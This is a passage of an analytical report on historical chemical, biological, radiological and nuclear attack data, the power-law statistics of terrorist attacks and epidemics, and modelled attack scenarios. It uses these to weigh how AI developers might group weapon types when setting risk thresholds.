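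POICN also flags events of "heightened interest" to people concerned about mass-casualty terrorism. An event gets the flag if it caused at least five casualties or if it involved a chemical warfare agent, fissile material or a moderately sophisticated weapon. At least half of the chemical incidents qualify. Because either harm or weapon type is enough, a plot that hurt nobody can get the same flag as an attack that injured thousands. The flag helps researchers find cases to study, but it cannot show how many events were severe.

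*Global Chemical, Biological, Radiological, & Nuclear Data Suite & Portal* (Binder, 2025) reports on POICN's successor, which holds 593 events from 1990 to 2024. Of these, 284 were attacks or attempted attacks, with 546 known deaths from CBRN effects and at least 5,845 injuries. The version of the database that ended in 2020 had 980 deaths. The total fell by almost half even though the period covered got longer, so the researchers must have changed what they counted, perhaps by excluding deaths from other weapons used in the same attack.

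*Global Characteristics of Chemical, Biological, and Radiological Poison Use in Terrorist Attacks* (Aydin, 2020) shows the same sensitivity. Aydin combined the GTD with a RAND Corporation database and found 446 events with 4,093 deaths, more than four times as many deaths as Tin and colleagues found in 390 events. The attackers also used another means of harm in about a third of Aydin's events, so bombs and guns may explain many of the deaths. Aydin could confirm poisoning in only 208 events.

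### The comparison with explosives

Clauset and Young's *Scale Invariance in Global Terrorism* used a different database, covering 1968 to 2004, and counted deaths and injuries together. Among attacks that hurt at least one person, those with chemical or biological weapons averaged 199 casualties, about ten times the average of 20 for those with explosives.

Almost all of that difference comes from Tokyo. The published average and standard deviation fit a set of just 26 chemical and biological attacks, with 5,167 casualties between them. Tokyo accounts for 5,012. The other 25 attacks therefore averaged about six casualties each, fewer than the average bombing. The largest explosive attack in the data, the 1998 bombing of the US embassy in Nairobi, caused 5,291 casualties, slightly more than Tokyo. (Clauset and Young's main interest was in fitting power laws, curves that describe how the frequency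 of attacks falls as their size rises.)

The GTD gives a less clear result. Regens, Schultheiss and Mould (2015), in *Regional Variation in Causes of Injuries among Terrorism Victims*, calculated injuries per successful attack for 1970 to 2013. Suicide bombings averaged 25, vehicle bombings 19 and other explosives fewer than four. The totals from Tin and colleagues work out at 39 injuries per chemical attack. Without Tokyo the average is 23, which is about the same as for suicide and vehicle bombings and much higher than for other explosives. But a few other large events raise this average too. One tear gas attack injured 1,500 people, according to Castro-Delgado, Campillo Palma and colleagues (2025), in *Changing patterns in chemical terrorism 1970–2021*.

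Death tolls support the critics more clearly. Tucker thought the Tokyo attack probably killed fewer people than a conventional bombing would have, and Neuroskeptic contrasts it with the London bombings of July 2005, which killed 52 people. The Oklahoma City bomb killed 168. A Somali committee counted 587 deaths from a 2017 truck bomb in Mogadishu, more than Binder's total for all CBRN attacks in 35 years.

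Success rates are harder to compare than casualties, because the START codebook defines success differently for different attacks. A bombing succeeds if the bomb detonates, even if it hurts no one. An attack with a chemical, biological or radiological weapon normally counts as an unarmed assault, which succeeds only if it injures someone. Castro-Delgado and colleagues report that 78 percent of chemical attacks succeeded. Anyone who used that figure and the same database's success rate for bombings as P in the formula N × P × h would be comparing how often chemical attacks injure someone with how often bombs detonate.

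*Should conventional terrorist bombings be considered weapons of mass destruction terrorism?* (2017) argues that US law should separate conventional bombings from WMD attacks because they differ in likelihood, casualties and the emergency response they need. The data support the difference in likelihood, since bombings are far more common, but support the difference in casualties mainly at the extremes.

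### Typical attacks and the worst cases

The published totals are enough to work out that the median number of deaths per attack is zero for both chemical and biological weapons. The median is less sensitive than the average to one huge event. Binder's text gives 65 attacks with known deaths but puts their share at 31.3 percent, which would mean 89 attacks. The number of deaths is unknown in another 28. Even if the higher figure is right, all 28 unknown cases were fatal, and every fatal attack was chemical, 117 of about 237 chemical attacks would have killed anyone, which is less than half. For biological attacks, the nine deaths in the GTD can have come from at most nine of the 31 attacks.

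The table compares these medians with the worst non-state attack and a larger event, which may be a state attack, an accident or a natural outbreak.

| Weapon type | Median deaths per non-state attack | Worst non-state attack | Larger comparison case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 0 | Uganda, 2000: 200 deaths | Halabja, 1988: about 3,200 to 5,000 deaths; Bhopal, 1984: at least 3,787 |
| Biological: toxins and non-transmissible agents | 0 for all biological attacks | Anthrax letters, 2001: 5 deaths | Sverdlovsk leak, 1979: at least 66 deaths |
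| Biological: transmissible agents | 0 for all biological attacks | Oregon salmonella attack, 1984: 751 ill, no deaths | 1918 influenza: 17 million to 100 million deaths |
| Radiological | 0 | No deaths in any recorded attack | Goiânia accident, 1987: 4 deaths |
| Nuclear | No attacks | No attacks | Hiroshima, 1945: about 70,000 to 140,000 deaths |
| Conventional bombs | 0 for terrorist attacks of all kinds | Mogadishu, 2017: 587 deaths | Tokyo air raid, March 1945: about 100,000 deaths |

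*Chemical Warfare Agents in Terrorist Attacks* (Tin, Pepper and colleagues, 2021) describes the Ugandan case as a cult-related mass murder. The largest death toll in the data of Castro-Delgado and colleagues is also 200, from an attack whose agent they could not classify. If this is the same event, nobody has established which chemical was involved in the deadliest chemical attack on record.

Median harm is nearly the same across the weapon types. It is also similar for conventional weapons, since only 7,088 of the 19,907 terrorist attacks in Clauset and Young's data hurt anyone. A developer who looked only at typical attacks would have no reason to treat CBRN weapons differently from guns and bombs.

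The figures in the last column, by contrast, run from four deaths to tens of millions. Weapon type is therefore a poor guide to the harm a typical attack does but a much better guide to how bad the worst one could be, at least when transmissible agents have their own row. Without that row, "biological" would run from the five deaths in the anthrax letter attacks to the about 50 million in the 1918 influenza pandemic. That range is seven orders of magnitude, compared with between four and five from Goiânia to Hiroshima.

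Death tolls vary less within the chemical row, but still widely. Castro-Delgado and colleagues divide chemical attacks into ten groups by agent, and in every group the most common number of deaths is zero. The highest death toll from a single attack ranges from zero for mercury to 65 for tear gas and 200 for unclassified agents. For nerve agents and related compounds it is 60, so the Tokyo attack was not the deadliest in its group. That maximum is also lower than the one for tear gas, so toxicity alone evidently does not determine how many people die.

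The worst cases in the row for conventional bombs can mislead, because death tolls don't show how much effort an attack took. The firebombing of Tokyo in March 1945 killed about as many people as the atomic bomb on Hiroshima, but it took nearly 300 bombers instead of one. The effort required is what matters for judging what a small group could do with a model's help.

### Do most chemical and radiological attacks cause limited casualties?

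Most chemical attacks by non-state groups are small. At least half killed nobody, and the agents in Binder's database appear to have injured people in only 56 percent of all CBRN attacks. This does not mean that chemical attacks do little harm overall, because a few large events make up much of the total. In the GTD figures, the Uganda event accounts for 22 percent of deaths from chemical attacks, and the Tokyo event accounts for 41 percent of injuries.

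The claim should be limited to terrorist attacks, because the state attack on Halabja contradicts it. A company would be wrong to apply it to chemical attacks in general.

Twelve radiological attacks killed no one, but this is weak evidence that such attacks are rarely deadly. At 95 percent confidence, the true share that kill someone could still be as high as 22 percent. Ten of the twelve also involved monazite, a weakly radioactive mineral, so they are almost no evidence of what a device with a strong source would do. The version of POICN that runs to 2020 lists 57 events involving radiological material, including plots, with 50 injuries and no deaths. The Goiânia accident is better evidence that casualties would be limited, but it is a single case. Most estimates of economic loss have to come from modelled attacks.

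An attack on a nuclear target isn't necessarily a nuclear attack either. *50 Years of Terrorism against the Nuclear Industry* counts 91 incidents in the Global Terrorism Database, with 19 deaths and 117 injuries. About half of the injuries came from one violent protest in South Korea in 2003 against a planned waste dump.

### Why the record is a poor guide to the future

There have been very few serious events, so excluding Tokyo and Uganda substantially changes the averages for chemical attacks. The biological record contains nine deaths. Reporting also varies by country. The United States accounts for 21 percent of the events in Binder's database, and China's unusually high total comes almost entirely from 22 events that its government attributed to one group in 1998.

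Binder finds that the non-state actors who pursue these weapons also generally lack significant chemical or biological skills. Aum Shinrikyo had unusual money and ambition, but its many attempts to use biological agents in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. Since 2011, every biological attack or attempt in the database has involved a toxin, which cannot spread from person to person. Low death tolls may therefore reflect the attackers' failures more than the weapons' limits. If an AI model helped attackers avoid such failures, past average death tolls would become a worse guide in the cases that matter most.

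Police stopped many plots before an attack, and plotters are known to have abandoned 32 others, 12 of which led to a plot with conventional weapons. This substitution makes it harder to estimate how much harm a safeguard prevents. If a model refuses to help with a chemical attack, the person may turn to a bomb, which could kill more people, judging by the deaths in past attacks.

Skill is only part of the explanation. START's database of individual attackers includes 12 people who each killed at least five others, for a total of 203 deaths. All 12 had criminal rather than ideological motives, and only one was known to have an advanced education. A separate database of criminal events, most of them from 2014 to 2023, lists at least 3,180 injuries in only 71 entries. That is more than half as many injuries as the ideological database lists for 35 years. A model's developer has no reason to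 care whether a poisoner has a political goal, but an analysis limited to terrorism leaves these cases out.

The databases also mix different kinds of non-state attacker. At least 43 percent of the attacks in Binder's data took place during an insurgency, and insurgents often have territory, money and time that a terrorist cell lacks. The famous cases are even more mixed, and include attacks by states and cults, accidents and natural outbreaks. Halabja is evidence of the harm an air force can do with a chemical weapon, and Bhopal of the harm a large industrial stock can do. Both are evidence about h in the formula but not about P, because neither shows how likely a small group is to cause the same harm.

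No deliberate attack is known to have caused a pandemic, so the historical frequency for the worst tier of harm is zero, and estimates of the harm have to come from natural outbreaks such as the 1918 influenza. Those estimates could be too high, because a deliberate release might fail at once, as most biological attacks have. They could also be too low, because an attacker might choose an agent for its effects.

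## Statistics of the largest events

One attack, in Tokyo, accounts for almost all of the difference in average casualties between chemical or biological weapons and bombs. When one event can outweigh hundreds of others, statisticians can fit a curve to the largest events alone and use it to estimate how often an even larger one should occur. Researchers have done this for terrorist attacks and for epidemics, with very different results.

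### How a power law works

Most of these studies fit a power law. For events that kill x people, it has the form

p(x) ∝ x^(−α)

Here p(x) is the relative frequency of events of size x, ∝ means "is proportional to", and α (alpha) sets how quickly frequency falls as size rises. An event twice as large is a quarter as frequent if α is 2 and an eighth as frequent if α is 3, so a smaller α means more very large events. The formula usually holds only above some minimum size, x_min.

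For questions of risk, the share of events that reach or exceed a given size is more useful. Adding up p(x) from x upwards gives

share of events of size x or more = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

With α = 2.4, each tenfold increase in size cuts the share of events that large by a factor of about 25 (10^1.4). The factor is the same from 10 deaths to 100 as from 1,000 to 10,000, so the curve has no point that separates ordinary events from catastrophes.

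Extreme values are much rarer under a bell curve than under a power law. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007) illustrate the difference in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* by supposing that the heights of Americans followed a power law with roughly the true average. Nearly 60,000 people would be as tall as the tallest man on record, who stood 2.72 metres, one would be as tall as the Empire State Building, and most of the rest would be tiny.

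The value of α also determines whether the mean is finite. The mean is the sum of each size multiplied by its frequency, so a size x contributes x × x^(−α), or x^(1−α). These contributions shrink fast enough for the sum to be finite only when α is above 2. The variance, which measures how widely events scatter around the mean, involves x² and is finite only when α is above 3. When α is between 2 and 3, it can take a very large number of events for the sample average to get close to the true mean.

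Real death tolls are finite, so in practice an "infinite mean" is an average that keeps jumping as new record events occur. Some epidemic studies report the exponent of the second formula, which is smaller by one, so one must be added to their exponents to compare them with the terrorism figures.

### Terrorist attacks since 1968

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch used a database then run by the National Memorial Institute for the Prevention of Terrorism, with 28,445 attacks from 1968 to June 2006. Each entry covers one target in one city on one day, so September 11 appears as three attacks. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed an average of 4.35 people each, with a standard deviation of about 32, so the average describes very few of them.

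To fit the curve, Clauset and colleagues tried many values of x_min and used maximum likelihood to find, for each one, the α that made the observed attacks most probable. They then kept the x_min whose curve lay closest to the data. For deaths, this gave α = 2.38 (standard error 0.06) among the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people. The fitted distribution therefore has a finite mean and an infinite variance. They concluded that the worst attacks belong to the same pattern as the others and need no separate explanation.

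The exponent depends somewhat on how people compiled the data. It stayed near 2 for about thirty years, then rose to about 2.5 after 1998, when the database began to include many more domestic attacks. Domestic attacks tend to be smaller, so leaving them out made large attacks look more common than they were.

The same study splits attacks by weapon, although here it counts deaths and injuries together.

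| Weapon | Attacks with casualties | α (standard error) | Fit starts at | Largest attack, casualties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical or biological | 19 | 1.5 (0.2) | 1 casualty | 5,012 |
| Fire | 133 | 1.9 (0.1) | 2 | 1,200 |
| Other or unknown, including September 11 | 1,000 | 2.17 (0.09) | 5 | 5,010 |
| Firearms | 4,603 | 2.37 (0.05) | 5 | 1,058 |
| Explosives | 4,869 | 2.52 (0.07) | 49 | 5,213 |
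| Knives | 254 | 2.6 (0.2) | 3 | 107 |

At face value, chemical and biological weapons have by far the heaviest tail, with an α low enough to make the mean infinite. Nineteen attacks are weak evidence for this estimate, and Clauset and colleagues acknowledge that the database's figure for Tokyo is too high. However, leaving Tokyo out raises the exponent only to roughly 1.6, because maximum likelihood uses the logarithms of the sizes, which reduces the weight of one huge event.

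A bigger problem is that the rows describe different parts of their distributions. The curve for explosives starts at 49 casualties, so it covers only large bombings. The curve for chemical and biological weapons starts at one casualty, so attacks with a handful of victims largely determine its slope. For this reason, and because casualties include mild injuries, the chemical and biological row is poor evidence about how many people the next large attack would kill, though it is some evidence that these attacks vary enormously in size. The row also combines the two weapon types, so it can't be used to tell whether their tails differ.

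Clauset and colleagues also use what they call a toy model to suggest why attacks might follow a power law. The model assumes that the potential severity of an attack grows exponentially with planning time, while the chance that the plotters get to carry it out shrinks exponentially. Severity then follows a power law, with α equal to 1 plus the ratio of the rate at which plots fail to the rate at which severity grows. If states keep slightly ahead of plotters, the ratio is a little above 1 and α is a little above 2.

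If something like this is right, an AI model that made planning more productive would raise P, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and also lower α, making the tail heavier. An α of 2.4 corresponds to a failure rate 1.4 times the growth rate, so a 40 percent rise in the growth rate would lower α to 2, where the mean becomes infinite. The mathematical model is too simple for that number to be reliable, but it shows that uplift could change the sizes of attacks as well as their frequency.

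### The probability of an attack the size of September 11

Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events*, asked how surprising the September 11 attack on New York was, given the other attacks of its era. Their data covered 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007. The New York attack killed 2,749 people by their figure, and the next largest, coordinated truck bombings in Sinjar, Iraq, killed about 500.

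They first removed the New York attack so that it could not influence the estimate of its own probability. Next they drew thousands of random samples from the remaining attacks, fitted a curve to the upper tail of each, and calculated the chance that at least one attack would kill 2,749 people or more. The spread of these estimates shows how much the result depends on which attacks happened to occur.

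They also tried other curves, including the log-normal, in which the logarithm of the size follows a bell curve, and the stretched exponential. Both eventually fall faster than any power law, but over a limited range they can look almost the same as one.

| Curve fitted to the tail | Chance of at least one such attack, 1968–2007 | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Log-normal | 11% | 6–17% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 12–27% |
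| Power law starting at 10 deaths | 30% | 20–41% |
| Power law with a flexible starting point | 35% | 18–67% |

A short calculation gives a probability close to the power-law results. The data include 994 attacks with at least 10 deaths. With α = 2.4, the chance that a given one of them reaches 2,749 deaths is (2,749 / 10)^(−1.4), or about 0.0004. Multiplying by 994 gives an expected 0.38 attacks of that size, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), about 32 percent.

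The data aren't enough to determine which curve is right. In 2007 Clauset and colleagues rejected the log-normal, but when Clauset and Woodard compared the curves only for attacks with at least 10 deaths, the difference in fit could easily have been due to chance. Curves that fit about equally well therefore give probabilities that differ by a factor of three. Even so, all of them support the main finding that September 11 was unlikely but not an anomaly, because they all put its probability well above 1 percent, the level below which Clauset and Woodard would have called it statistically unlikely.

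Some of the other choices change the estimate even more. For rich countries alone, the estimate is 3 percent if the method sets where the tail starts, and 23 percent if the tail starts at 10 deaths. The Global Terrorism Database, which uses a broader definition of terrorism, gives an estimate of 53 percent, with an interval from 12 to 85 percent.

Splitting the attacks by weapon also has a large effect. When Clauset and Woodard fitted a separate curve to each weapon type and combined the results, the overall probability rose to 56 percent. Explosives contributed the most, at 37 percent. Chemical and biological weapons together contributed 2.3 percent, with an interval from zero to 8.5 percent. Attacks with these weapons had a heavier tail, but their rarity at every size mattered more.

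In the formula N × P × h, a heavy tail raises h, the expected harm from a success, but the product can still be low if N, the number of attempts, is small. The forecasts for 2012 to 2021 depended heavily on N. With about 2,000 deadly attacks a year, as in 2007, the three curves gave a 19 to 46 percent chance of another attack on the scale of September 11. With 400 a year, they gave a 4 to 12 percent chance.

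### A worked example

Take α = 2.4 and a minimum of 10 deaths, which is close to the fits for terrorism. The share of these attacks that kill at least 1,000 people is

(1,000 / 10)^(−1.4) = 100^(−1.4) ≈ 0.0016

That is 0.16 percent, or about one attack in 630. To find their share of expected deaths, weight each attack by the number of people it kills. This multiplies p(x) by x, so the exponent becomes α − 2 instead of α − 1:

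(1,000 / 10)^(−0.4) = 100^(−0.4) ≈ 0.16

Attacks that kill at least 1,000 people make up 0.16 percent of the attacks but account for about 16 percent of the expected deaths. The mean of a power law is x_min × (α − 1) / (α − 2), which here is 10 × 1.4 / 0.4 = 35 deaths. Among attacks with at least 1,000 deaths, the same formula gives a mean of 3,500. Multiplying 3,500 by 0.0016 gives about 5.5 deaths, which is 16 percent of 35. The median attack kills only about 16 people.

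Small changes in α have large effects on these results:

| α | Share of attacks with at least 1,000 deaths | Their share of expected deaths | Mean deaths per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 | 0.06% | 6% | 27 |
| 2.5 | 0.10% | 10% | 30 |
| 2.4 | 0.16% | 16% | 35 |
| 2.3 | 0.25% | 25% | 43 |
| 2.1 | 0.63% | 63% | 110 |
| 2 or less | 1% or more | Undefined | Infinite |

Clauset and Woodard report α as 2.4 with an uncertainty of 0.1. Given that uncertainty alone, the largest attacks could account for between 10 and 25 percent of deaths. The calculation also extends the curve beyond the recorded attacks. About 6 percent of the expected deaths come from attacks that would each kill at least 10,000 people, several times the death toll of the worst attack in the data.

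Under the example's assumptions, attacks with more than 50 deaths, the level at which SB 53's casualty test applies, make up about a tenth of attacks with 10 or more deaths but about half of the expected deaths. A threshold of 1,000 deaths, as in the UK's National Risk Register, would exclude 84 percent of the expected deaths from attacks like those in the record. That threshold may still be sensible for the strictest safeguards.

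### Epidemics

*Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) covers 72 epidemics that each killed at least 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to COVID-19. The median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. The 18 epidemics that killed a million people or more account for over 98 percent of all the deaths, and the three largest (the Black Death, the Plague of Justinian and the 1918 influenza) account for almost three quarters. A threshold of a million deaths would therefore exclude three quarters of the epidemics but less than 2 percent of the deaths.

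Cirillo and Taleb track the largest event's share of total deaths as events are added to the data. If the mean is finite, this share should shrink towards zero. For epidemics it shows no sign of doing so, and the Black Death still accounts for about 39 percent of the total. In the data of Clauset and colleagues, the attack on New York accounts for about 7 percent of deaths. Comparing these two percentages exaggerates the difference between epidemics and attacks, because the list of attacks is far longer, and the largest event in a longer list normally has a smaller share.

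The fit to the 25 or so epidemics with more than 200,000 deaths supports the same conclusion. Cirillo and Taleb measure the tail by a parameter ξ (xi), equal to 1 / (α − 1), and the mean is infinite if ξ is above 1. They estimate ξ at 1.62, which by coincidence also gives an α of about 1.62, compared with 2.4 for terrorism.

No disease can kill more people than are alive, so the true mean must be finite. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the scale so that the world's population lies at infinity, fit the curve on the stretched scale, and convert the result back to real death tolls. Their estimated average for epidemics above 200,000 deaths is 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. For all 72 epidemics, the average rises from 4.9 million to about 7 million. On this view, the raw average is too low because the record is too short to contain the worst epidemics that could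 happen.

Epidemics have such heavy tails partly because their growth compounds. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (Taleb, 2020) points out that the growth rates of epidemics can vary modestly while their death tolls follow a power law. An outbreak that doubles every seven days grows about 1,000-fold in ten weeks, while one that doubles every five days grows more than 16,000-fold. Harm from bombs and chemical releases doesn't compound in this way, since it is limited by the number of people within reach.

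Such a record can go out of date quickly. Cirillo and Taleb entered COVID-19 in April 2020 with 133,500 deaths, which put it among the mid-sized epidemics on their list. The World Health Organization's later estimate of excess deaths would make it the sixth largest.

Marani, Katul and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, collected a larger set of 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, although only 182 had a known duration and death toll. They left out later epidemics, and any that vaccines or treatments had ended, so that the data would reflect spread without effective medicine. They measured intensity, meaning deaths per year as a share of the world's population, rather than total deaths. The 1918 influenza had an intensity of 5.7 deaths per thousand people per year.

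The intensities also fit a curve with a power-law tail whose α is about 1.71. This is close to Cirillo and Taleb's figure, but the agreement is only rough because intensity and total deaths are different quantities. Marani and colleagues treated the curve as constant over the centuries but let the number of new epidemics per year vary, because it had varied ninefold. The chance of an extreme epidemic is therefore roughly proportional to the rate at which diseases emerge.

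Marani and colleagues' estimates of frequency have changed since publication. The original article put the average wait for an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at 400 years, given the recent rate of new epidemics. PNAS then published *Correction for Marani et al., Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2023). Another version of the abstract, presumably the corrected one, gives 879 years, with an interval from 730 to 1,081. The exponent of the tail is the same in both versions, so the revision changes the estimated frequency of such epidemics but not the shape of the curve.

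The original article also gave a 38 percent chance of experiencing a pandemic like COVID-19 in a 100-year lifetime. That figure predates the correction and refers to a pandemic with eight times COVID-19's death rate, the rate the team assumed COVID-19 would have had without lockdowns and other measures.

Other researchers get much higher frequencies. *Pandemic risk* cites a modelling exercise for the insurance industry that put the annual chance of an influenza outbreak on the scale of 1918 at 0.5 to 1 percent, or once every 100 to 200 years. An average wait of 879 years means about 0.11 percent a year. That figure covers every disease, so it should be higher than an estimate for influenza alone. The definitions of scale differ, but probably not enough to explain a four- to ninefold gap.

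### Do the epidemic data really follow a power law?

In *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, Corral (2020) reanalysed Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal curve fits them at least as well as a power law. The log-normal describes all 72, while the power law fits acceptably only above about 33,000 deaths. Corral then generated artificial epidemics from the log-normal curve and ran the same checks on them. The artificial data looked just like the real data, including the apparent signs of an infinite mean, even though a log-normal always has a finite mean.

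Corral also found that the exponent rises with the cut-off used to define the tail. Expressed as α, it is about 1.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths and 1.45 above 360,000, and it passes 2 for the very highest cut-offs. A true power law should give roughly the same exponent at every cut-off, whereas a log-normal produces this kind of upward drift. A positive ξ doesn't prove much either, because the standard way of estimating it from the largest values can only give positive results.

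The list of epidemics is also incomplete. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, it contains only the Black Death. It includes almost no smaller epidemics from the earlier centuries, and it omits ten epidemics with more than 10,000 deaths that appear in a single Spanish source. Cirillo and Taleb had tested their result by changing every death toll by up to 20 percent and by dropping up to seven epidemics at random, and ξ stayed above 1. Corral replies that dropping epidemics from an incomplete list can't correct for the ones that were never on it. This objection seems right, and it also applies to his own log-normal fit.

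Cirillo and Taleb's estimate of ξ is 1.62 with a standard error of 0.52, which puts it only about 1.2 standard errors above 1, the level at which the mean becomes infinite. They accept that more data might show that the mean is finite, but argue that the variance would still be infinite and sample averages still unreliable.

The dispute matters less for policy than it might seem, because Corral's log-normal curve also has an extremely heavy tail. He calculated the expected final death toll of an epidemic that has already killed a million people. Past epidemics of that size averaged 21 million deaths, while the log-normal gives about 109 million and the power law gives infinity. On his published parameters, more than half of the log-normal's expected deaths come from epidemics larger than the world's population, so it needs a ceiling just as the power law does. Corral warns that the risks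 from a log-normal tail "can be enormous". Both curves have fat tails in the ordinary sense, although Corral, Cirillo and Taleb reserve the term for power laws.

Corral thinks theory could support a power law. In the simplest model of contagion, each infected person infects R others on average. If R is below 1, the outbreak dies out while it is small, and if R is above 1, it may grow without limit. Outbreak sizes follow a power law, with an α of 1.5, only when R is exactly 1. People respond to large epidemics with countermeasures that push R down towards 1, which could keep it close to 1 in real epidemics. He regards this as an idealised argument that can't make up for weak data.

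Combining data from different groups can also create the appearance of a power law. *The power law in human mobility is a mixture artifact* (2026) examines how far 1,537 people travel. Individuals' largest trips failed a test for a power law 53 percent of the time, but pooled samples of the same size failed only 17 percent of the time. Most of the apparent power law came from combining people who did not individually follow one. The epidemic data combine plague, cholera and influenza across 2,500 years, and the terrorism data combine dozens of conflicts, so their apparent power laws could also result from pooling. Clauset and colleagues found that attacks with each weapon type, tested separately, were compatible with a power law, but several of those groups are small, and tests on small samples seldom reject any curve.

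### What different tails mean for grouping

Suppose that two weapon types are used in equally many attacks with at least 10 deaths, but the power-law exponent α is 2.4 for the first and 2.1 for the second. The median attack kills 16 people with the first weapon and 19 with the second, but the mean is 35 deaths for the first and 110 for the second. The same uplift would therefore add about three times as many expected deaths with the second weapon, so the two should have different capability thresholds.

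In the worked example, an attack that kills at least 10 people kills 35 on average. Cirillo and Taleb estimate that an epidemic that kills at least 1,000 people kills about 7 million on average. The minimum death tolls differ, so the ratio between the averages isn't exact, but no reasonable adjustment would bring them close together.

Pooling weapon types makes this harder to see. When several power laws are combined, the one with the smallest α dominates at large enough sizes, even if events of that kind are rare. In a single CBRN category, the worst cases would therefore involve transmissible pathogens, while most ordinary cases would be small chemical attacks.

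The tails differ mainly because some agents are transmissible. The statistics therefore support separating transmissible agents from everything else more strongly than separating biological weapons from chemical ones. They do not imply that every weapon type needs its own threshold.

Weapons with different tails can still share a limit on risk. If a company set one limit for expected deaths per year, a model would reach it at a smaller increase in P for the weapon with the heavier tail. But such a limit requires an actual value for h, and the statistics are weakest on that value.

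### The case against relying on the tails

The most obvious objection to these estimates is that the samples are small. The estimate for chemical and biological attacks rests on 19 events, and the one for epidemics on about 25 that each killed more than 200,000 people. Curves that fit the data equally well give probabilities for an attack as large as September 11 that differ by a factor of three. For pandemics, some imply a finite mean and others an infinite one. A company that based its safeguards on a particular value of α might have to change them whenever someone revised a database.

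Curves are also easy to extend far beyond their data. In a 2021 conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic that kills most of the world's population should now occur on average within 12,000 years. They assumed that a vaccine would take about a year, so to kill that many people before then, the pandemic would have to be nearly a hundred times as intense as the 1918 influenza, the most extreme event in their record. The data provide no evidence that the same curve holds at that intensity.

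A further objection is that the terrorism data have almost no bearing on engineered pathogens. The vast majority of the attacks are bombings and shootings, and the most severe biological attack among them is no guide to contagion on a global scale. Epidemic data are closer to the subject, but natural outbreaks give no information about P, and the lists include only outbreaks that grew large enough for someone to record. Multiplying 7 million deaths by the number of attempts would be a serious mistake.

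The forecasts also assume that the future resembles the past. Clauset and Woodard treat attacks as independent draws from one unchanging distribution, and they list technology among the factors likely to invalidate that assumption over the long term. An AI model that gave many more people expert help would be such a change. Better vaccines and surveillance also change the risk, so data from before 1945 may overstate the harm a natural epidemic would do today.

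These objections rule out reading a numerical threshold off a fitted curve. They matter much less for separating transmissible agents from other weapons, because that distinction depends on how the harm grows and would hold even if the estimate of α were far off. Developers can also take transmissibility into account when designing tests, before anyone has estimated a tail.

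## Modelled attacks and expert forecasts

Analysts model nuclear terrorism and deliberately started pandemics because there are no past cases to count. They split an attack into steps, estimate the probability of each step from whatever evidence exists, and multiply the results.

Most models follow the formula N × P × h. Estimates of N, the number of attempts, come from past plots, intelligence or expert opinion, and estimates of P from the chances at each step. For deaths, h combines exposure and consequences:

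h = people exposed × share of the exposed who die

Economic losses need a separate calculation, which depends mainly on how long an area stays closed. Evidence on consequences is usually better than evidence on what terrorists will attempt, because governments have studied blast, radiation and toxicity for decades. Many studies therefore leave out N and P and estimate only the consequences of a successful attack. Readers often mistake the resulting death tolls for forecasts.

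### Weapons compared side by side

The Office of Technology Assessment's *Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993), written for the US Congress, compares single military strikes on an unprotected city of 3,000 to 10,000 people per square kilometre. A nuclear weapon about the size of the Hiroshima bomb would be lethal over 7.8 square kilometres, killing about 23,000 people at the lower density and 80,000 at the higher.

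On the same assumptions, anthrax would kill 30,000 to 100,000 people, the nerve agent sarin only 60 to 200, and a one-megaton hydrogen bomb 570,000 to 1.9 million. By death toll, anthrax is therefore comparable to the atomic bomb and sarin to conventional explosives. This supports the critics who wanted to remove chemical weapons from the WMD category.

The ranges reflect only differences in population density. In another comparison, with larger attacks, the Office of Technology Assessment also varied the weather. Estimated deaths then ranged from 300 to 8,000 for sarin and from 130,000 to 3 million for anthrax. All these figures are for a state's weapon that works as intended, so they estimate h for a capable military, not for a small group.

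The US Department of Homeland Security drafted 15 planning scenarios in 2004 and 2005 with terrorists in mind. According to the National Academies, it chose them to cover a plausible range of the events that posed the greatest risk to the country. The *National Planning Scenarios* describes the set as the minimum needed to develop a range of response capabilities, and assigns no probabilities. Hospitals and local agencies used the scenarios' figures to plan capacity. AHRQ's *Adapting Community Call Centers for Crisis Support*, for instance, lists the casualties and evacuations in each scenario for people who run telephone helplines.

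The table combines figures from the official scenarios with those in Brookings' *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016). Later versions changed some of the numbers.

| Scenario | Deaths and injuries | Economic loss | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 10 kilotons | Hundreds of thousands of casualties | Hundreds of billions of dollars | A large city, with 3,000 square miles contaminated |
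| Anthrax | 13,000 dead or injured | Billions | Extensive contamination of a city |
| Plague | 2,500 dead, 7,000 injured | Millions | Some spread between people before containment |
| Pandemic influenza (natural) | 87,000 dead, 300,000 in hospital | $70 billion to $160 billion | A fairly mild strain |
| Nerve agent | 5,700 dead, 300 injured | $300 million | 95 percent of people in the affected buildings die |
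| Blister agent | 150 dead, 70,000 in hospital | $500 million | Many people exposed, few of them fatally |
| Chlorine | 17,500 dead, 100,000 in hospital | Millions | A large population nearby |
| Dirty bomb | 180 dead, 270 injured at each site | Up to billions | Explosion causes the deaths, contamination the losses |
| Livestock disease | None | Hundreds of millions | Farms lose animals and trade |

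The three chemical scenarios cause between 150 and 17,500 deaths, and the deadliest kills more people than the anthrax scenario. Ranking the scenarios by economic loss gives a different order. The chlorine scenario kills almost a hundred times as many people as one dirty bomb but costs less, because the gas disperses while radioactive contamination remains.

For anthrax, the Department of Homeland Security expected 13,000 dead or injured, while the Office of Technology Assessment's highest figure is 3 million dead. Much of the gap between the two studies comes from differences in the assumed attacker, and some comes from medical treatment. An AI developer who wanted a value of h for "biological weapons" could find support for either number.

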